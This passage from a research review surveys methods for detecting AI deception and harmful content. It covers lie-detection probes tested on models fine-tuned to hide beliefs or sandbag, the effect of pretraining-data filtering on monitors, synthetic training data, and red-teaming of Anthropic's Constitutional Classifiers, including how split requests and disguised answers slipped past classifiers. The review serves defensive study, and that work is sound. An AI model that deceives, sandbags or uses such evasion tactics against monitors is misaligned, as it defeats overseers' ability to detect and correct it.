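The biggest gain was on a part of MASK where models lie about facts they know. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, and a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

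Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes to match. Their main figure for matched probes is too favourable, because it relies on picking the best probe for each dataset from its test results, which nobody can do before the deception occurs. To check how much of the gain was luck, they picked the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. The same probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Some probes therefore do suit some datasets, but finding them this way still requires labelled examples of the right kind of lie.

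In a fairer test, they generated new data for each of the 16 types and used the probe with the same name. The matching probe beat the standard probe for 12 types and ranked among the top three for eight. This supports using a matching probe when a team can name the type of deception in advance. However, the lies were again instructed, and many of the probes detected several of the types easily.

Cooney and colleagues also tried the more varied training data from this project across a wide range of models. Median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest replies left unflagged) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

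Training a probe on part of the target dataset helped far more than matching. On nine of the ten datasets, such a probe scored at least 0.993 on the rest of the dataset. Some of that advantage must come from quirks of each dataset that would be absent elsewhere, so the advantage is an upper limit on what real examples would add.

*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, divides misbehaviour more finely, into 18 "misalignment indicators", smaller thought processes that may occur in several kinds of misbehaviour. It trains linear probes to find these indicators in generated conversations. Across five misaligned behaviours, the probes had an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks unlike their training data, which matched a strong language-model judge. They raised few false alarms on benign conversations.

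That is much better than the 0.70 to 0.75 of the fine-tuned lie detectors. Dividing deception into indicators might improve transfer, since a new deception might combine familiar parts. But the tests and models differ, so neither the higher figure nor the match with a judge shows that the division caused the improvement. It remains a promising hypothesis until someone compares this method, on the same tests, with a single probe trained on the same conversations labelled only as misaligned or not.

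### Whether staged lies are deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. (Chughtai also worked on Apollo's probes.) They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and they argue that existing tests contain no examples that anyone can confidently label this way. Hopkins and colleagues drew two of their three explanations from this argument.

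A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may not be deceiving them strategically, just as a stick insect fools predators without planning to. A model that lies in a role-play may be writing a character who lies, rather than lying to the user. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK scenario about a Secret Service agent questioned by the president, it wrote a dramatic scene that described the agent's rigid posture. When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

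Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make it admit otherwise. They think Gemini may have accepted the claim. Probes do well in a similar false-identity setting in Liars' Bench, where Apollo's standard probe scored 0.984 in tests by Natarajan and colleagues. If the models in that setting believed what they said, the probe was detecting something other than lying, perhaps the instruction to persuade.

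If the objection is right, a detector trained on sycophancy might miss sandbagging because the two have nothing in common inside the model. That failure would not show whether a detector trained on some real deceptions could catch others. Successful transfer between staged lies would be equally weak evidence that the detector would catch a scheming model. A team that wants to catch both sycophancy and sandbagging would still need examples of both, whether or not they count as real deception.

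Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones. They do not claim that these detectors will fail. They consider several workarounds, including basing labels on a model's written reasoning, fine-tuning models to hold a secret belief, and broadening the target to any statement the model knows to be false. They find each useful but incomplete.

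### Lies with evidence of a contrary belief

Cooney and colleagues combined two of these approaches. They reviewed seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models of their own, which reason in writing before they answer. One type treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender, and another deliberately fails at maths. They relied mainly on the written reasoning as evidence that a model believed something different from its answer, and discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of such a belief.

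To check that the belief was more than a memorised line, they gave the models unfamiliar tasks that depended on it. For example, a French translation of "I was very pleased" needs a different ending if the speaker is a woman. The models with a secret about gender acted on the belief in 60% of such cases with one base model and 78% with the other. On 94% of new problems, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

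The researchers trained their detectors on prompted lies, then compared how well they worked on other prompted lies and on lies from these models trained to lie. They tested Apollo's probe, the older method of asking unrelated questions, and a new "Did-You-Lie" probe. For the new probe, they ask the model whether it just lied and read its activations at the yes or no.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
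|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

This is a substantial reply to Smith and colleagues, because transfer also failed where there was good evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it said. Part of the failure came from the threshold. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time. But if its threshold flagged 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that it caught only about 5% of the lies.

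Cooney and colleagues also prompted models to keep the gender secret without fine-tuning them. The Apollo probe did badly even on these models, so this style of lie was too different from the lies it was trained on. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, although its training lies were about which country a city is in. It seems to have generalised to a new subject but not to lies produced by fine-tuning.

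A prompted judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours it because it could read the liars' reasoning, and the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the secret. This selection also limits how well the experiment answers Smith and colleagues, who warn that a future model might deceive without writing its intention down. The researchers also didn't train a probe on some of the trained liars and test it on others, which Cooney and colleagues propose as a next step, so the experiment can't show how much such training would help.

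They distinguish two uses for a lie detector. One is to support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, which requires verified beliefs and far better detectors. The other is to help auditors find bad behaviour. A detector can be useful for this even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying, and Smith and colleagues' objection matters less here.

### Lies that nobody requested

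Another reply is to study models that lie without instructions. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive and compared the results with instructed deception. A probe trained on the spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. A probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The loss was much greater when the probe also had to classify the type of deception: after training on instructed lies, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

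Examples of spontaneous deception were scarcer but more useful for training the probe. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the obvious ones. Luikham also suggests that noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on features of one setting.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a larger gap at a fixed threshold. A detector trained on instructed lies flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle. That is a fair point about the labels, but human readers are also most likely to miss subtle lies.

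### Shortcuts in the training data

Some of these failures may have a simpler cause than the nature of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the same model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, so the definition does not depend on intent.

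In the easier test, true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's instructions. In the harder test, both answers followed the same character prompt. A third test compared true answers that disobeyed an instruction with false answers that obeyed it. For example, when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the true answer was in round brackets and the false one in square brackets. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

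| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie follow-up | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same plus a third topic and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

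Most of the probes had apparently learned to treat obedient answers as honest. This could also explain the reversed results on Liars' Bench, though nobody has tested that directly. A model that denies knowing how to do something dangerous is behaving roughly as its safety training taught it to, so a probe that tracks obedience would rate the denial as honest.

Von Klinski and colleagues developed the probe in the last row. Its extra data consists of yes-or-no questions with an instruction to always give the wrong answer. The researchers inserted both answers and labelled them by whether they were true, so in this data the false answer was the one that followed the instruction. The probe's training data covered only cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and included no characters, but the probe ranked the characters' falsehoods almost perfectly. On two other models, its AUROC was also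 at least 0.900 in both character tests.

This is the best evidence so far that well-chosen simple data can replace examples of the target. The probe's success on the obedience test is less surprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that shortcut after seeing how other probes failed. A team facing an unknown deception would have no such failures to learn from. The probe detects false statements of fact, so it would not help with a misleading omission or a deliberately bad chess move. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt.

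## What happens to detection when harmful text is removed from pretraining

Von Klinski and colleagues' best probe had no flat-earthers among its labelled examples, but the Llama model it reads was surely pretrained on plenty of flat-earth text. The same is true of nearly every language-model detector described so far. A team can leave a harm out of any detector's labelled examples, but keeping it out of the underlying model requires removing the harmful text from the pretraining data and training the model again from the start, which is expensive.

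The ideal experiment would train two models on the same text, except with the harmful part removed for one of them, and then build the same detector on each. The difference in recall at the same false positive rate would show how much pretraining on harmful text affects detection. The detector built on the filtered model would be about as close as anyone can get to a language-model detector with no exposure to harmful text.

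Developers already filter pretraining text, though usually to change what a model writes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing harmful and sexual content before training, and describes plans for filters that target individual harms. Any monitor built on such a model will have the same gaps in its pretraining data.

### Toxicity classifiers built on filtered models

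The early experiments were on toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or threatening language. Researchers could filter text by its score from Perspective API, a widely used tool that rates from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a text toxic.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. Their strictest filter removed every page that scored above 0.05 for toxicity, which left 22% of the collection. They fitted a toxicity classifier to the models' internal representations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, was 0.78 with the model trained on unfiltered pages and 0.73 with the model trained on filtered pages.

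That is a modest drop for a filter that removed 78% of the pages, and some of it may have nothing to do with toxicity. The filtered model was worse at predicting text of every kind, and roughly matched an unfiltered model a third of its size. Welbl and colleagues don't give a classifier score for that smaller model, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from removing toxic text in particular. Filtering did hurt prediction more on toxic text. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 7% on the least toxic pages and by 34% on the most toxic.

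The filtered models' loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on other tweets, and more on text about actresses than on text about male actors. Toxicity classifiers tend to give high toxicity scores to harmless text by or about minorities, so a strict filter removes a lot of it. A detector built on the resulting model might have more trouble with harmless text that is easily mistaken for toxic, such as an ordinary mention of a gay person, but nobody measured this.

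Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) compared many more filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, using 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text, then tested it on other examples from the same collections. The last column below gives the average percentage change across the four tests, relative to the unfiltered model in the same set of results.

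| Pretraining text from C4 | Share kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, first set of results | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | |
| Toxicity above 0.3 removed | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% |
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% |
| Unfiltered, second set of results | 100% | 93.1 | 91.0 | 87.4 | 83.5 | |
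| Low-quality pages removed | 46% | 93.3 | 91.4 | 89.9 | 86.6 | +1.8% |

Most of the drop in detection performance from the strictest toxicity filter was on DynaHate, a collection of adversarial examples. Fine-tuning on labelled examples didn't fully make up for what the model had missed in pretraining. A milder filter, which removed only pages that scored above 0.5, lowered the average score by only 1.8%. When the model was pretrained on the Pile, a more varied collection, even the 0.3 threshold lowered the average by only 2.7%.

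A smaller dataset can't explain these losses, because the quality filter removed more than half of C4 and toxicity identification still improved. (A caption in the paper calls this a decrease, but the scores go up.) That filter keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher text quality than less toxic ones, and that books were well written and full of profanity. So the quality filter may have increased the share of toxic text in the training data, although the paper doesn't establish this.

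A small gain on a single test could be noise, since the two rows for unfiltered text differ by almost two points on one test. The fall from 84.2 to 75.6 is much harder to dismiss. The general case for quality filters has also weakened since. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that with enough computing power the best filter is no filter, though it studies model performance, not toxicity detection.

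### Adding toxic text back

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added harmful text to pretraining data instead of removing it. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a constant amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, and varied 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25%. They then gave each model four worked examples and asked it whether texts from the ToxiGen dataset were toxic. Detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan grew. The paper shows this as a curve and doesn't list the scores.

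The researchers also looked for toxicity inside the models by fitting a separate probe to each of the 384 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes for the 25% model were more accurate on average than those for the 0% model, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The average gain was small, but more heads in the 25% model reached high accuracy, and a developer would pick the best heads for a detector. The researchers also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 11 were toxic words in the 25% model, which was trained on 4chan text, compared with about 6 in the 0% model.

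Their explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in, so rare concepts end up sharing directions with unrelated ones. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over all other concepts j

where each v is the direction of a concept, scaled to length 1. A value of 1 means that some other concept lies along exactly the same line. In a toy network with 12 sequences to represent in four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare sequence fell as it became more common in the training data. For a probe, high entanglement would mean false alarms, since text about the other concept would raise the toxicity score too.

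The comparison has two weaknesses. The 25% model trained on about 28% more text in total, which may explain some of its advantage. The experiment also lacks a model with no exposure to toxic text, because the 0% model trained on C4, and Welbl and colleagues found that about 0.6% of C4 pages score 0.5 or more on Perspective.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, then added harmful web text in altered forms for any remainder. Another model had rewritten some of this text to explain the danger and turned the worst of it into requests with refusals. In some runs, a special marker also flagged harmful passages. Linear probes separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the altered material was introduced earlier, especially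 with the markers. Because the markers are labels, the result is stronger evidence that labelled exposure helps detection than that removing all harmful text hurts it.

### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering works much better against some things than others. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters without text on biological threats. Their stronger filter removed the around 8% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on one test of threat-related biology, with no apparent loss of other knowledge. The safeguard also held up through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far longer than earlier methods.

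Toxicity is different, because a model trained on some toxic text can be easier to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues found that a model with 10% 4chan in its training data wrote more toxic text by default, but its toxicity score on ToxiGen prompts fell to 8 out of 100 when they adjusted its activations to suppress toxicity. The score of the model trained only on C4 fell to 20, with about the same loss of general language ability. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four immediately after pretraining.

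O'Brien and colleagues suggest reconciling these results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge, such as a scientific fact, is precise and comes from few documents, so a filter can remove it durably. A propensity, such as a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests, needs no precise facts and can emerge without the documents that a filter would remove. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits the evidence reasonably well.

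How durable the removal appears depends on the measure. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model needed to train on only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered model's loss on such articles. This doesn't contradict the biology result, because predicting the next word of a medical article is easier than answering an expert's question. It might even be good news for someone building a monitor on a filtered model, if a small amount of training restores what the monitor needs, but neither paper measured detection.

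### Recognising a subject without having studied it

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within them. With the strongest filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one generated the claim "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" in response to a user.

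Rathi and Radford then trained a linear probe on each model to tell medical tokens from others, using about two million labelled tokens. The probes on filtered models were only slightly worse than those on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. So a model with almost no medical knowledge can still support a good detector of medical text.

They think the probe succeeds by separating tokens the model has trained on from tokens it has not. To test this, they fitted new probes to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The filtered models performed poorly, as one would expect if both subjects were unfamiliar to them. The small image network trained on cats had similar trouble with dogs.

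This may also explain why toxicity detection gets worse after filtering. The filtered data still contains most of the words used in insults, in other contexts, so insults don't look unfamiliar to the model.

Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, and the results depended on the filtering method. Removing medical tokens doubled the refusal rate on new health questions, relative to the unfiltered model, without notably increasing refusals of other requests. The model filtered by document refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. This is worrying for detection because the filters for dangerous biology described above remove whole documents.

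All of these detectors still had labelled or worked examples of what they were looking for. A stricter test would use a detector trained only on benign examples, on a model pretrained without the harmful text. If harmful text stands out because it is unfamiliar to the model, such a detector might do quite well without labels, but it would presumably also flag harmless subjects the model had never read about. The local-sparsity detector did flag unfamiliar harmless text.

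### Weapons protocols and insults

Knowledge and propensity both describe what a model does when it writes. A detector classifies text instead, and what it needs depends on how fine a distinction it has to draw.

The medical experiment suggests that a filtered model, given enough labels, could flag any conversation about dangerous virology. Allowing a vaccine laboratory's routine protocol while stopping one that would make a virus more dangerous is closer to telling neurology from infectious disease, because both protocols are full of unfamiliar terms. An attacker could also split a protocol into steps that use only everyday laboratory words. Nothing would then look unfamiliar, and the model would need the knowledge that the filter removed to recognise the danger.

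The prompt could supply some of that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models multiple-choice questions about biological threats, along with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the models did well. A monitor might therefore be able to use a written guide to what makes a protocol dangerous. This is a guess, since answering a question from a passage is easier than judging a protocol that the guide doesn't mention.

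Recognising insults seems to need less specialised knowledge. After training on labelled examples, the toxicity detectors performed only a few per cent worse in most of the tests above. But some abuse uses coded phrases or numbers that only members of a particular forum understand, and a model that wasn't trained on text from that forum would interpret them literally. This might explain the larger losses on DynaHate, though they could equally be due to a weaker grasp of sarcasm or implication.

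No published study from 2026 appears to have measured how well a filtered model detects harmful requests or dangerous actions. Rathi and Radford tested detection of a harmless subject, and Sam and colleagues tested on general web text. The experiment looks feasible because O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models. Someone could fit the same type of probe to each model, using dangerous biology requests and closely matched benign ones, and compare recall at a 1% false positive rate.

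### A monitor that has read more than the model it watches

A developer could build the monitor on a separate model from the one it deploys, and include dangerous text only in the monitor's training data. Users could then not extract the dangerous knowledge from the deployed model, and the monitor, which outputs only a score, would still recognise it.

The filters that clean pretraining data are already detectors of this sort. One of them, HateBERT, is a version of the language model BERT with further training on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse, as *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six methods of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for Anthropic. One of them trains a "canary" model on harmful documents and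 flags a text x of n tokens when

(1/n) × log(p_canary(x) / p_base(x))

is large, where p_base comes from an ordinary model. This is the likelihood ratio from the theory section, per token, with the canary supplying the estimate of how harmful text is distributed.

On synthetic test documents, a prompted monitor built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples came second with 0.94. On real pretraining text, the fine-tuned model did better. Filtering with it alone cut a new model's accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. When texts were removed only if the prompted monitor flagged them too, accuracy rose slightly instead. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents were unlike real ones, and that labelled examples conveyed details of the harm that a prompt did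 not.

Pretraining a detector on more text about its subject doesn't always improve it. When Rathi and Radford built their medical filter, they tried pretraining its underlying model on a mixture that was half medical articles. The F1 score rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on one set of documents and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. The original web text already contained some medical content, which was apparently enough.

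Nobody seems to have tested how well a monitor pretrained on harmful text can check the conversations of a model pretrained without it. Results from filtering documents may not carry over, because a filtered model will sometimes produce nonsense containing dangerous words. A monitor trained on real protocols might raise a false alarm or might correctly classify the text as useless. The monitor would still be needed, since a filtered model can use dangerous information that it finds with a search tool. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model would then have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, which would give a monitor more text to examine.

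The same choice arises for misbehaviour by AI systems themselves. Chen, Tucker and colleagues propose filtering out research that describes how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers, partly because such text may make a model more likely to do so. If a company did this and then prompted the same model to monitor its agents, the monitor would lack much of the knowledge it needs. Training a separate monitor on unfiltered text would mean paying for a second pretraining run, unless a small monitor is good enough. The medical filter used a model of only 224 million parameters, but spotting a medical term is much easier than spotting sabotage.

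## How well a few, synthetic or red-team examples substitute for real ones

A team that can't afford a second pretraining run can still train its detector on some examples of the harm. It may have a few real ones, perhaps from a single confirmed incident, and it can use a language model to write more. It can also pay people to attack the system and train the detector on their attacks.

### Training a probe on one to ten harmful examples

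Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how to train probes with only one to ten harmful examples but plenty of benign ones. One task was to find spam in emails from the company Enron, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The other was to find dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. For each task, they trained some probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, and others on the same few harmful examples plus a large benign set (1,750 emails or 340 honest answers).

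The table shows how much the extra benign examples changed the results, averaged over the five probe designs with the highest AUROC. Recall is at a 1% false positive rate. The last row shows results for the email probes on spam text messages.

| Test | AUROC, 1–10 harmful examples | Recall, 1–10 harmful examples | AUROC, 50–150 harmful examples | Recall, 50–150 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
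| Enron spam | +0.045 | +9.3 points | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| MASK honesty | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text-message spam | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

A simple calculation suggests why benign examples help most when harmful ones are scarce. Suppose a probe's direction is the average harmful activation minus the average benign one, and that both kinds of example vary equally around their averages. With n harmful and m benign examples, the squared error in the direction is proportional to 1/n + 1/m. This sum is 0.4 with five examples of each kind, and about 0.2 with either five harmful and 1,750 benign examples or ten of each. Extra benign data can help about as much as doubling a balanced set, but it can't remove the 1/n part of the error. With 100 harmful examples, the error is so small that halving it makes little difference.

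The text-message results are a reason for caution, though Tyagi and Heimersheim call them inconclusive. A large set of Enron's ordinary emails may mostly help a probe learn what is normal at Enron. A team with five confirmed cases of sabotage by an AI agent would want to catch the sixth in a different project, and that task is more like the last row of the table than the first. The averages are also for the designs that turned out best, which a team with five examples would have trouble identifying in advance.

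### Generating more examples from a few

Tyagi and Heimersheim also gave the real spam emails to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to write new ones with different structures. Doubling the harmful set this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 and their recall by 10.4 percentage points. This was about as useful as doubling the number of real emails.

Performance fell when generated emails brought the set of harmful examples to ten or 20 times its original size, especially if there were very few real ones to start with. At 20 times, GPT-4o-mini had written 95% of the harmful examples. All the benign emails were real, so a probe could do well in training by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that this kind of overfitting happened, and when they read the generated emails they found that some were very similar to one another.

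How much generated data was safe to add depended on the probe. Probes that compared a text with the average harmful and benign activations got much worse with more generated data, probably because the generated emails shifted the harmful average towards their own activations. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features kept improving even at 20 times. A team with three real examples could not easily tell which pattern its own probe would follow, because it would have almost no real examples left to test on.

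### Building a classifier from a written list

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models whose fine-tuning starts from a written description of the harm instead of a few real cases. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a subject such as chemical weapons.

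1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted content. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes buying restricted chemicals and the permitted list includes school chemistry. The permitted list also names crimes that have nothing to do with chemistry, because this classifier has only one harm to detect.
2. A "helpful-only" model, one trained to be helpful but not to refuse, writes requests for all the categories on both lists, along with harmful and harmless responses. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
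3. A program multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
4. In some versions, a language model also acts as an automated red team. It receives descriptions of known jailbreaks, outlines a new attack and fills in the conversation. The developers add roughly as many harmless questions about the same dangerous topics. These attacks and questions together make up less than 2% of the training data.
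5. The developers train one classifier on users' inputs and another on the model's outputs, and add a large pool of ordinary harmless text. The output classifier gives a new score at every token, so the system can stop a response partway through.

This process uses no real weapons plots, but it still exposes the classifiers to a lot of harmful material. The helpful-only model learned about chemical weapons in pretraining. Published jailbreaks guided the third and fourth steps, and the developers chose thresholds that caught as many attempts as possible in a dataset of jailbreaks. A generator pretrained without the dangerous text, like the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, would presumably write much less convincing harmful examples.

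### How well the synthetic data worked

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with a public bounty programme. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine got past six questions at that standard.

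The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for use in a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted content, more data and more kinds of augmentation. A model guarded by these classifiers blocked more than 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the augmentation step, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

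This is a test of novel form, because the techniques were new to the classifiers but all the attempts concerned ten questions about chemical weapons, the harm described in the constitution. False alarms were also more common close to that subject. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of users' harmless conversations about chemistry, and wrongly flagged 26% of very difficult chemistry exam questions.

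The trained classifiers did better than a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a prompted monitor, even when the prompt included 32 examples from the training data. So thousands of synthetic examples added something that a description and a few examples did not. Because Sharma and colleagues didn't train a classifier on real attacks for comparison, the experiment doesn't show how well the synthetic data substituted for real data.

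### When attack data makes a classifier worse

Adding attacks to the training data did not always help. Many of the automated red team's attacks got past the target model's refusals, but the responses didn't answer the harmful question. Training on these attacks lowered the classifiers' scores because text that wasn't really harmful was labelled harmful. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared each response with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question and kept the attack only if the two shared enough information.

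Red-team data improved the prototype, but the developers left it out of the later chemical weapons classifiers. In preliminary experiments, some supposedly benign questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they blurred the boundary the classifier had to learn. Sharma and colleagues warn that they did not test all their practical advice in controlled experiments.

*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes software that generates training data from a written policy, reports similar difficulties. A model asked only for "unsafe" examples produces what its developers trained it to consider unsafe, which may differ from what the policy prohibits. Many of these examples are actually benign, and training on them makes a model refuse too often. Teams may also have few models to choose from, since many licences forbid using a model's outputs to train other models.

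Good harmless examples mattered as much as good attacks. When Sharma and colleagues added harmless examples generated from the permitted list to the pool of ordinary harmless text, robustness at a fixed false positive rate improved by more than 40%. A classifier trained without harmless examples near the boundary gives high scores to some harmless text that falls there, so developers have to raise the threshold, and the classifier then misses more attacks.

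### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that the earlier classifiers missed. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through harmless material. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer so that it looks innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the question.

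Cunningham and colleagues addressed these attacks without new examples of them, by replacing the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the request. Their ordinary input classifier, trained on the usual synthetic data, worked well as an exchange classifier without special training. To save money, they later added a cheap first stage, which in the final version is a linear probe on the protected model's activations. The table gives the results of paid red-teaming, where a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

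| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts | Computing cost relative to the older system | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

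Red-teamers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and it uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. The compute saving is the clearest result, while the evidence of greater robustness is weaker because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rounds of red-teaming also differed in their questions, payments and protected models. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two language-model stages, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

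The new design reduced refusals by less than the published comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the older design, but when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%.

The probe is interesting for a team with limited data because it stopped improving after about a quarter of the synthetic examples. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, it did almost as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Its mistakes also overlapped less with Haiku's than two fine-tuned classifiers' mistakes did with each other, so averaging the probe's and Haiku's scores caught more attacks than either did alone. Detectors trained on the same examples can evidently complement each other if they use different inputs.

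Real attacks played some part in this system. In the version with two language-model stages, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of their internal red-team examples. They tested the probe only on red-teamers whose exchanges were never used in training, which suggests that some other red-teamers' exchanges were. Their proposed improvements include more automated red-teaming and training data that looks more like real traffic.

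### Training a guard model to ignore directness

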